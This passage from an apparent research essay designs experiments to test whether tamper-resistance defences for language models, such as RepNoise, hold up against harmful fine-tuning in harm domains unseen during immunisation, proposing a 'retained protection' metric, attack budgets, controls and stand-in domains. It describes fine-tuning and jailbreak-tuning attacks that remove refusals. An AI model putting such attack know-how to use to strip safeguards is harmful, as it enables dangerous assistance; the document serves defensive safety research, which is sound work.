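Harm categories overlap, so researchers would have to check each domain's examples for material from the other seven. Each domain needs 2,100 pairs, with 1,000 for the defence, 1,000 for the attack and 100 for testing. After filtering BeaverTails for RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues had 18,106 usable questions, or about 1,300 per category. Most domains would therefore need new examples, and the same model should write all the answers so that the domains don't also differ in style.

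Eight further models could each be immunised on seven domains and attacked with the eighth. This would extend the idea of leaving out a category, and it would be closer to practice because no developer would release a model immunised only on fraud. Each model should have the same total number of immunisation examples as a single-domain model, since any improvement might otherwise come from the amount of data and not its variety.

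Researchers should also test each attacked model on all eight domains, not just the one used in the attack. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and training on hate speech might likewise make it stop refusing to help with fraud. If a model immunised on fraud scored 0.10 on fraud questions after training on fraud but 0.60 after training on hate speech, an attacker who wanted help with fraud would train it on hate speech.

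### Retained protection

Harmfulness scores from different domains aren't directly comparable, because a toxicity score of 0.7 for a sentence and a classifier's 0.7 for advice on fraud measure different things. It's easier to compare how much of the available protection survives a change of domain. For a given attack,

retained protection = (undefended − cross-domain) / (undefended − same-domain).

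All three terms are harmfulness scores after that attack. "Cross-domain" is the score of a model immunised on a different domain, and "same-domain" is the score of a model immunised on the attacker's domain. A value of 1 means the cross-domain defence works as well as a same-domain one, and 0 means it works no better than no defence. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the ratio unchanged, so differences between judges' scales matter less.

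Retained protection isn't an established measure, but it can be calculated from the protection score that Li and colleagues used for image models. It equals the cross-domain defence's score divided by the same-domain defence's score.

The RepNoise experiments provide enough data for an example. Under the medium attack, immunisation on BeaverTails carried over to toxic text with a retained protection of

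(0.74 − 0.65)/(0.74 − 0.05) = 0.09/0.69 = 0.13,

and in the reverse direction the value was

(0.73 − 0.43)/(0.73 − 0.10) = 0.30/0.63 = 0.48.

The other attack strengths give very different values.

| Immunised on → attacked with | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails → toxic text | −0.58 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Toxic text → BeaverTails | 1.24 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The negative value, (0.40 − 0.63)/(0.40 − 0.00), means the defence helped the attacker. The value of 1.24 means immunisation on toxic text worked better than immunisation on BeaverTails itself, which is hard to believe. Rosati and colleagues report 0.13 for the same-domain defence in this comparison, but 0.08 for apparently the same attack in their main results. With 0.08, the 1.24 drops to 1.08.

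A single figure can therefore be misleading. Someone who tested only the weak attack would conclude that immunisation on toxic text generalises perfectly, although only about a sixth of the protection remained under the strong attack. Researchers should report the value for every attack strength and give most weight to the lowest value, because the attacker chooses the learning rate.

The ratio also becomes meaningless when the same-domain defence fails. With one of the alternative seeds, the RepNoise model scored 0.75 after the strongest same-domain attack, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model, so the denominator is −0.02. A cross-domain defence that lowered the score by 0.10 would then have a retained protection of −5. A sensible rule is to average the scores over seeds before dividing, and to calculate the ratio only if the same-domain defence lowers the score by at least 0.2.

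A model with high retained protection can still be unsafe. If the undefended model scores 0.80 and both defended models score 0.55, retained protection is 1, but both defended models are still harmful. The original scores should therefore appear beside the ratio, as they do in Li and colleagues' results. When they raised the attacker's learning rate tenfold, the protection scores of immunised image generators fell sharply. The undefended generators' similarity to the artist changed by at most 0.024, while that of the immunised generators improved by 0.072 to 0.209. The attack had therefore become more effective against the immunised generators, and the fall wasn't just a side effect of a weaker comparison model.

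A final score can also hide a delay, so it helps to calculate the same ratio for the number of steps each model takes to cross the harmfulness threshold:

retained delay = (cross-domain − undefended) / (same-domain − undefended).

If the undefended model crosses the threshold after 50 steps, the model with a same-domain defence after 2,000, and the model with a cross-domain defence after 60, the defences add 1,950 and 10 steps respectively. The retained delay is therefore 10/1,950, or about 0.5%.

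### Separating style from meaning

Comparing the digit experiments with the language experiments can't show why their results differ. The digit tests changed only style, while the tests on unseen harms changed the meaning and often the style, and also used a different kind of model. A two-by-two experiment would separate these factors.

| | New style, same meaning | New meaning, same style |
|---|---|---|
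| Images | Immunise against house-number digits, attack with handwritten digits | Immunise against house-number digits 0 to 4, attack with house-number digits 5 to 9 |
| Text | Immunise on fraud questions and answers, attack with the same kind of material rewritten in another style | Immunise on fraud, attack with hate speech in the same format and by the same writer |

Each cell needs its own undefended and same-domain models so researchers can calculate retained protection. The attacker should start with a new final layer in both image cells, because the model has no labels for the digits 5 to 9.

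The two-by-two experiment should use a defence that works the same way in all four cells. CLAMP is a possible choice, since Li and colleagues describe it as applicable to image generators, image classifiers and language models. Their experiments don't quite provide the comparison, because the attacker trained only a new final layer on the classifiers but trained small sets of added parameters inside the language models. The new experiment would need to use the same method of attack on both.

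If retained protection is high for new styles and low for new meanings in both images and text, the kind of shift explains the difference, and the digit tests were easy because they changed only style. If it is high for images and low for text under both kinds of shift, the difference comes from the models, perhaps from their size or what they learned before the defence. If it is low only for new meanings in text, that would suggest that language models separate harmful subjects in a way that has no counterpart in digit recognition.

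Published results cover some of the cells, but with different methods. In Wang and colleagues' digit tests, accuracy fell 95% as much when the target was unknown as when it was known (40.8 versus 43.1), so the barrier was nearly as effective on a new style of digits.

Those models were not attacked. Li and colleagues' comparison of synthetic and real immunisation pictures, which tested image classifiers under attack, belongs in the same cell because the classes stayed the same. Dividing their protection scores gives a retained protection of about 0.32 and 0.18 for the two sets of cars and −0.89 for flowers. The flower value is unreliable because even the defence built from real photographs had a protection score of only 5.6.

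For new meanings in text, RepNoise's test on left-out BeaverTails categories gives values close to 1 when the score for random unseen pairs is used as the same-domain score. So protection survived a change of meaning in text better than a change of style in images, which is the opposite of what one might expect. But the text and image tests used different defences, attacks and models, and the left-out categories may have overlapped with the others. No experiment seems to have tested new meanings in images.

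Style and meaning are also harder to separate in text than in images. Fraud questions contain words about money and hate speech contains words about groups of people, so answers will differ in vocabulary even when they share a format. There is also no reason to assume that rewriting a fraud question is as large a change as replacing printed digits with handwritten ones. Testing several sizes of shift in each cell would make the comparison fairer.

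### Controls

Testing the undefended model shows whether an attack works, and testing the same-domain model shows whether the defence works at all. Without both tests, a result can be impossible to interpret. On HEx-PHI, for example, the RepNoise model reached 0.74. Its retained protection was zero if an undefended model would also have reached 0.74, but about a fifth if the undefended model would have reached 0.90.

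To measure trainability, researchers should choose harmless tasks that the model does badly at first, so that learning is visible. Rosati and colleagues used such a task, turning descriptions of video games into structured records, and the undefended model's word-overlap score rose from 0.19 to 0.83. But this task has little in common with harmful ones. For the model immunised on fraud, a better test would be training on consumer advice about recognising scams, which draws on much of the same vocabulary and knowledge. A defence that blocked this training would be protecting against fraud by blocking the whole subject.

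People may also train a model on a harmless task before attacking it. Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise models on one of five harmless tasks, then attacked them with 1,000 BeaverTails pairs at the weak learning rate. For four tasks, the score after the attack was between 0.00 and 0.08. For the fifth, which used Dutch and English news reports, it was 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without prior training. A cross-domain defence could be even weaker after harmless training, so some of the harmless runs should end with an attack.

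Removing a model's refusals and teaching it a skill are different attacks, so experiments should also account for what the model already knows. Rosati and colleagues wanted to include malicious code but found that the models didn't refuse it, which left no safeguard to protect. Before building any defence, researchers should therefore check in each domain whether the undefended model refuses, and whether it answers competently once a short attack has removed its refusals. Domains where it already complies are unsuitable for testing refusals. Domains where it complies only after the attack and then gets the facts wrong belong in a separate analysis of how hard the skill is to teach.

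The knowledge test also needs a version that includes relevant documents in the prompt. Casper and colleagues point out that a model kept ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them if the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A defence may slow a model's learning of a subject without preventing it from using information in the prompt. If researchers provide documents in the tests after an attack but not before, they could mistake answers taken from the documents for knowledge the model gained during the attack.

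To help explain any generalisation that appears, researchers could also put a tenth model through the same defence as a control, with harmless questions in place of the harmful ones. If this model also resists attacks, its resistance comes from a general effect of the procedure, such as making the weights harder to train, and not from anything it learned about harm.

### Attack budgets and the number of runs

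The attacks need to use the same amount of training. In the RepNoise cross-domain test, the BeaverTails attack apparently lasted 125 steps and the toxic-text attack about 176, which makes the two directions harder to compare. In the crossed design, every attack could last 1,000 steps of eight examples each, drawn from either 100 or 1,000 distinct examples. The answers should also be of similar length, since longer answers provide more tokens to learn from at each step.

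Rosati and colleagues recommend varying the learning rate from one too low for the model to learn anything to one so high that it ruins the model. The useful range can be narrow. In their tests of the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat, the harmfulness score after an attack was 0.03 at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 0.14 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.72 at 4 × 10⁻⁵, and at 5 × 10⁻⁴ the model no longer wrote fluently. Researchers could find this range on the undefended model and choose three rates from it, one near the bottom, one in the middle and one near the top.

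With five seeds, the main experiment comes to

9 models × 8 attack domains × 3 learning rates × 2 sample sizes × 5 seeds = 2,160 runs.

Attacking each seven-domain defence with only the domain it omits adds 240 runs, and the control with harmless immunisation data adds another 240. Training the original nine models on two harmless tasks, at three learning rates and with five seeds, adds 270 more, bringing the total to 2,910.

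This is a lot for one research group, but feasible. RepNoise's attack on a seven-billion-parameter model took 26 minutes for 1,250 steps, so 1,000 steps would take about 21 minutes. At that speed, the 2,160 main runs would occupy one machine for about a month, or eight machines for four days. Building the defences and testing the models would take extra time.

A model with seven or eight billion parameters is probably large enough for a first experiment. *TamperBench* reports preliminary attacks on larger undefended models using only 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. These larger models were at least as easy to attack as the smaller ones, but defences might generalise differently at that size. Researchers could repeat a few of the most informative combinations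 on a larger model.

Five seeds are still not many. If a defence fails with one seed in five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five runs will show the failure. Each seed should control both the building of the defence and the order of the attack examples, because either can change the result. Varying them separately, with five seeds for each, would raise the main experiment to 9,840 runs, so this makes sense only for a few combinations.

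### Thresholds and judges

To measure speed, researchers should pause each attack after, say, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps and test the model. If a model doesn't cross the threshold within the 1,000-step budget, they should record its result as "more than 1,000", because recording 1,000 would understate the protection. They can still take the median over seeds with such entries, but not the average.

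The threshold Rosati and colleagues suggest, the undefended model's score before any attack, can be too strict for comparing how quickly attacks succeed. The RepNoise model immunised on BeaverTails scored 0.08 before the cross-domain attacks, already above the undefended model's 0.05, so it would have failed before the attacks began. A better threshold for this comparison is halfway between the undefended model's scores before and after a successful attack, or about 0.39 for BeaverTails. The strict threshold remains appropriate for claims that a model is safe.

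Testing all the attacked models on 100 questions from each domain would produce 1.7 million answers, even without the pauses. Rosati and colleagues put the cost of judging one evaluation set with an early GPT-4 at about $25. If that set had 330 questions, like HEx-PHI, judging all 1.7 million answers would cost around $130,000. A small classifier is much cheaper, which is partly why Rosati and colleagues trained their own.

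But a cheap judge may not work in every domain. Rosati and colleagues' classifier had a rank correlation of 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answers to 300 BeaverTails questions, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The correlation was 0.42 for Perspective and 0.17 for OpenAI's moderation service. A researcher who relied on OpenAI's service would have concluded that a successful attack had failed, because it gave the attacked model an average harm score of only 0.01 out of 1. GPT-4o-mini gave the same model 4.27 out of 5.

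Established safety tests don't fully agree either. *TamperBench* found that increases in its main harmfulness score after an attack correlated with increases on three other tests at 0.54 to 0.71. People should therefore rate a sample of answers from each domain, and researchers should use a classifier only where it agrees well with their ratings. The sample should include answers from attacked models, whose errors may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

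Fluency needs a separate check because a model can score 0.00 when its text has broken down. In a wider test of learning rates, Rosati and colleagues found that this happened to the RepNoise model at two rates, while the undefended model wrote fluently at the same rates. The runs with harmless tasks show whether the model breaks down under any training or only under harmful training.

### Choosing a distance in advance

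Researchers should decide how to measure the distance between domains before they attack any defended model. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by saying the two domains were too far apart.

For each domain, researchers would calculate the average gradient of the loss on harmful answers in the undefended model, then take the cosine between the gradients for each of the 28 pairs of domains. This cosine is more relevant to training than the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which would be close to its maximum for nearly every pair and so would barely distinguish them. The earlier toy model predicts that pairs with a higher cosine will retain more protection.

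This measure is the same in both directions, but protection may not be, as the RepNoise example suggests. Researchers could add a directional measure by training the undefended model on hate speech, for instance, and recording how harmful it becomes on fraud. The crossed design already includes these runs. A large effect would mean that the hate-speech data change something that fraud refusals also depend on, so a defence that protected this shared part might cover both domains.

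Each domain appears in 14 of the 56 cross-domain combinations, 7 times as the defence and 7 times as the attack, so one unusual domain could create an apparent trend. Researchers can test for this by leaving out each domain in turn and checking whether the relationship with distance remains.

### Safe stand-ins for dangerous subjects

Dangerous chemistry and hacking are among the most important domains to test, but testing them should not require publishing 2,100 competent answers about toxins. Rosati and colleagues consider such data especially risky when code for a successful attack is also public. They suggest keeping datasets private, using restrictive licences, relying on data that are already public, or building toy domains that only simulate harm.

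Image researchers already use harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the "harmful" tasks were classifying cars, dishes and flowers. Such tasks are useful because the defender tries to block them while the attacker tries to learn them.

For a language version, researchers could write a manual for a fictional chemical industry, with made-up compounds, reactions and safety rules. They would train the model to refuse questions about one class of products, and the attacker would then train it to answer them. Because the facts are invented, the model cannot have learned them earlier, and researchers can mark answers as right or wrong without judging whether they are harmful. Questions about the permitted parts of the manual would provide a closely related harmless task.

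Researchers could also study refusals using harmless subjects. They could train a model to refuse all questions about gardening and then see whether a defence built on cookery refusals protects the gardening refusals. This would test whether protection spreads between arbitrary forbidden subjects.

A model has no reason to represent stand-in topics such as gardening or fictional chemistry as harmful. If protection spreads between real harmful domains through a general signal for harm, tests on stand-ins will underestimate how far it spreads. They could also overestimate it, because refusals that researchers have recently trained in the same way may be more alike than refusals from a developer's original safety training. Before relying on stand-ins, researchers should also test real but less dangerous domains, such as petty fraud, and check that defences rank in the same order on both. They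 would still need a few runs on private data to confirm the results for the most dangerous subjects.

### Current benchmark practice

No public benchmark of tamper resistance seems to systematically hold out harmful domains. Published splits mostly separate individual examples rather than whole domains. In the language-model part of their study, Li and colleagues divided SG-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, into 596 examples for the defence, 238 for the attack and 358 for testing. This split ensures that a model can't pass just because the defence used the attacker's exact examples, but all three parts come from the same source.

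*TamperBench* already has much of what a crossed experiment requires. It would still need a fixed list of domains and a rule about which of them the defender may use. The rule would have to cover the choice of settings as well as training, because if researchers tune a fraud defence until it resists hate speech, hate speech is no longer an unseen domain.

Running the benchmark's search over 40 attack settings for every combination of nine models, eight domains and five seeds would also take a lot of compute, at 14,400 runs. Researchers could use the three fixed learning rates first, then run the full search only where protection seems to hold. They could then repeat those cases with a different method, such as jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples whose prompts also contain tricks for getting around refusals. One version of it was the most damaging attack on 14 of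 the 21 models in *TamperBench*. Changing the method only after testing the new domains would keep the effects of the two changes separate.

### Which results would count

Researchers should publish the criteria before the experiment begins. The table gives one possible set. It uses the lowest retained protection across the three learning rates and two sample sizes, with scores averaged over seeds.

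| Result for an unseen domain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| At least 0.8, with no failure in any seed and near-normal learning of harmless tasks | Supports generalisation to that domain |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8, or higher but with failures in some seeds | Weakens the claim: protection is partial or unreliable |
| Below 0.2, although the same-domain defence works | Refutes generalisation to that domain |
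| The undefended model stays harmless, the same-domain defence fails, or the model can no longer learn harmless tasks | Decides nothing about generalisation |

The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents researchers from moving them to suit the results. By these criteria, RepNoise would fail in both directions between BeaverTails and toxic text, with lowest values of −0.58 and 0.16. Each figure comes from a single run, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment before drawing that conclusion.

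The pattern across domains matters as much as the result for each one. If protection holds only for pairs of domains with similar gradients, the defence generalises only to similar domains, and a developer could try to cover the important harms with well-chosen samples. If it holds for hate speech, fraud and self-harm but not for hacking or chemistry, the defence probably protects refusals without slowing the learning of new skills. If protection is unrelated to the distance between domains, that would be evidence against the idea that it spreads through similar changes to the weights.

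Passing any number of tests cannot prove the claim that a defence covers all harms, although one clear failure would disprove that claim. Suppose a method passes all eight tests in which the defender leaves out one domain. Even if those domains were a random sample of possible harms and the tests were independent, the result would be compatible with failure on up to 31% of other domains at the 95% confidence level, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The real uncertainty is greater because researchers choose domains for which they have data rather than sampling at random.
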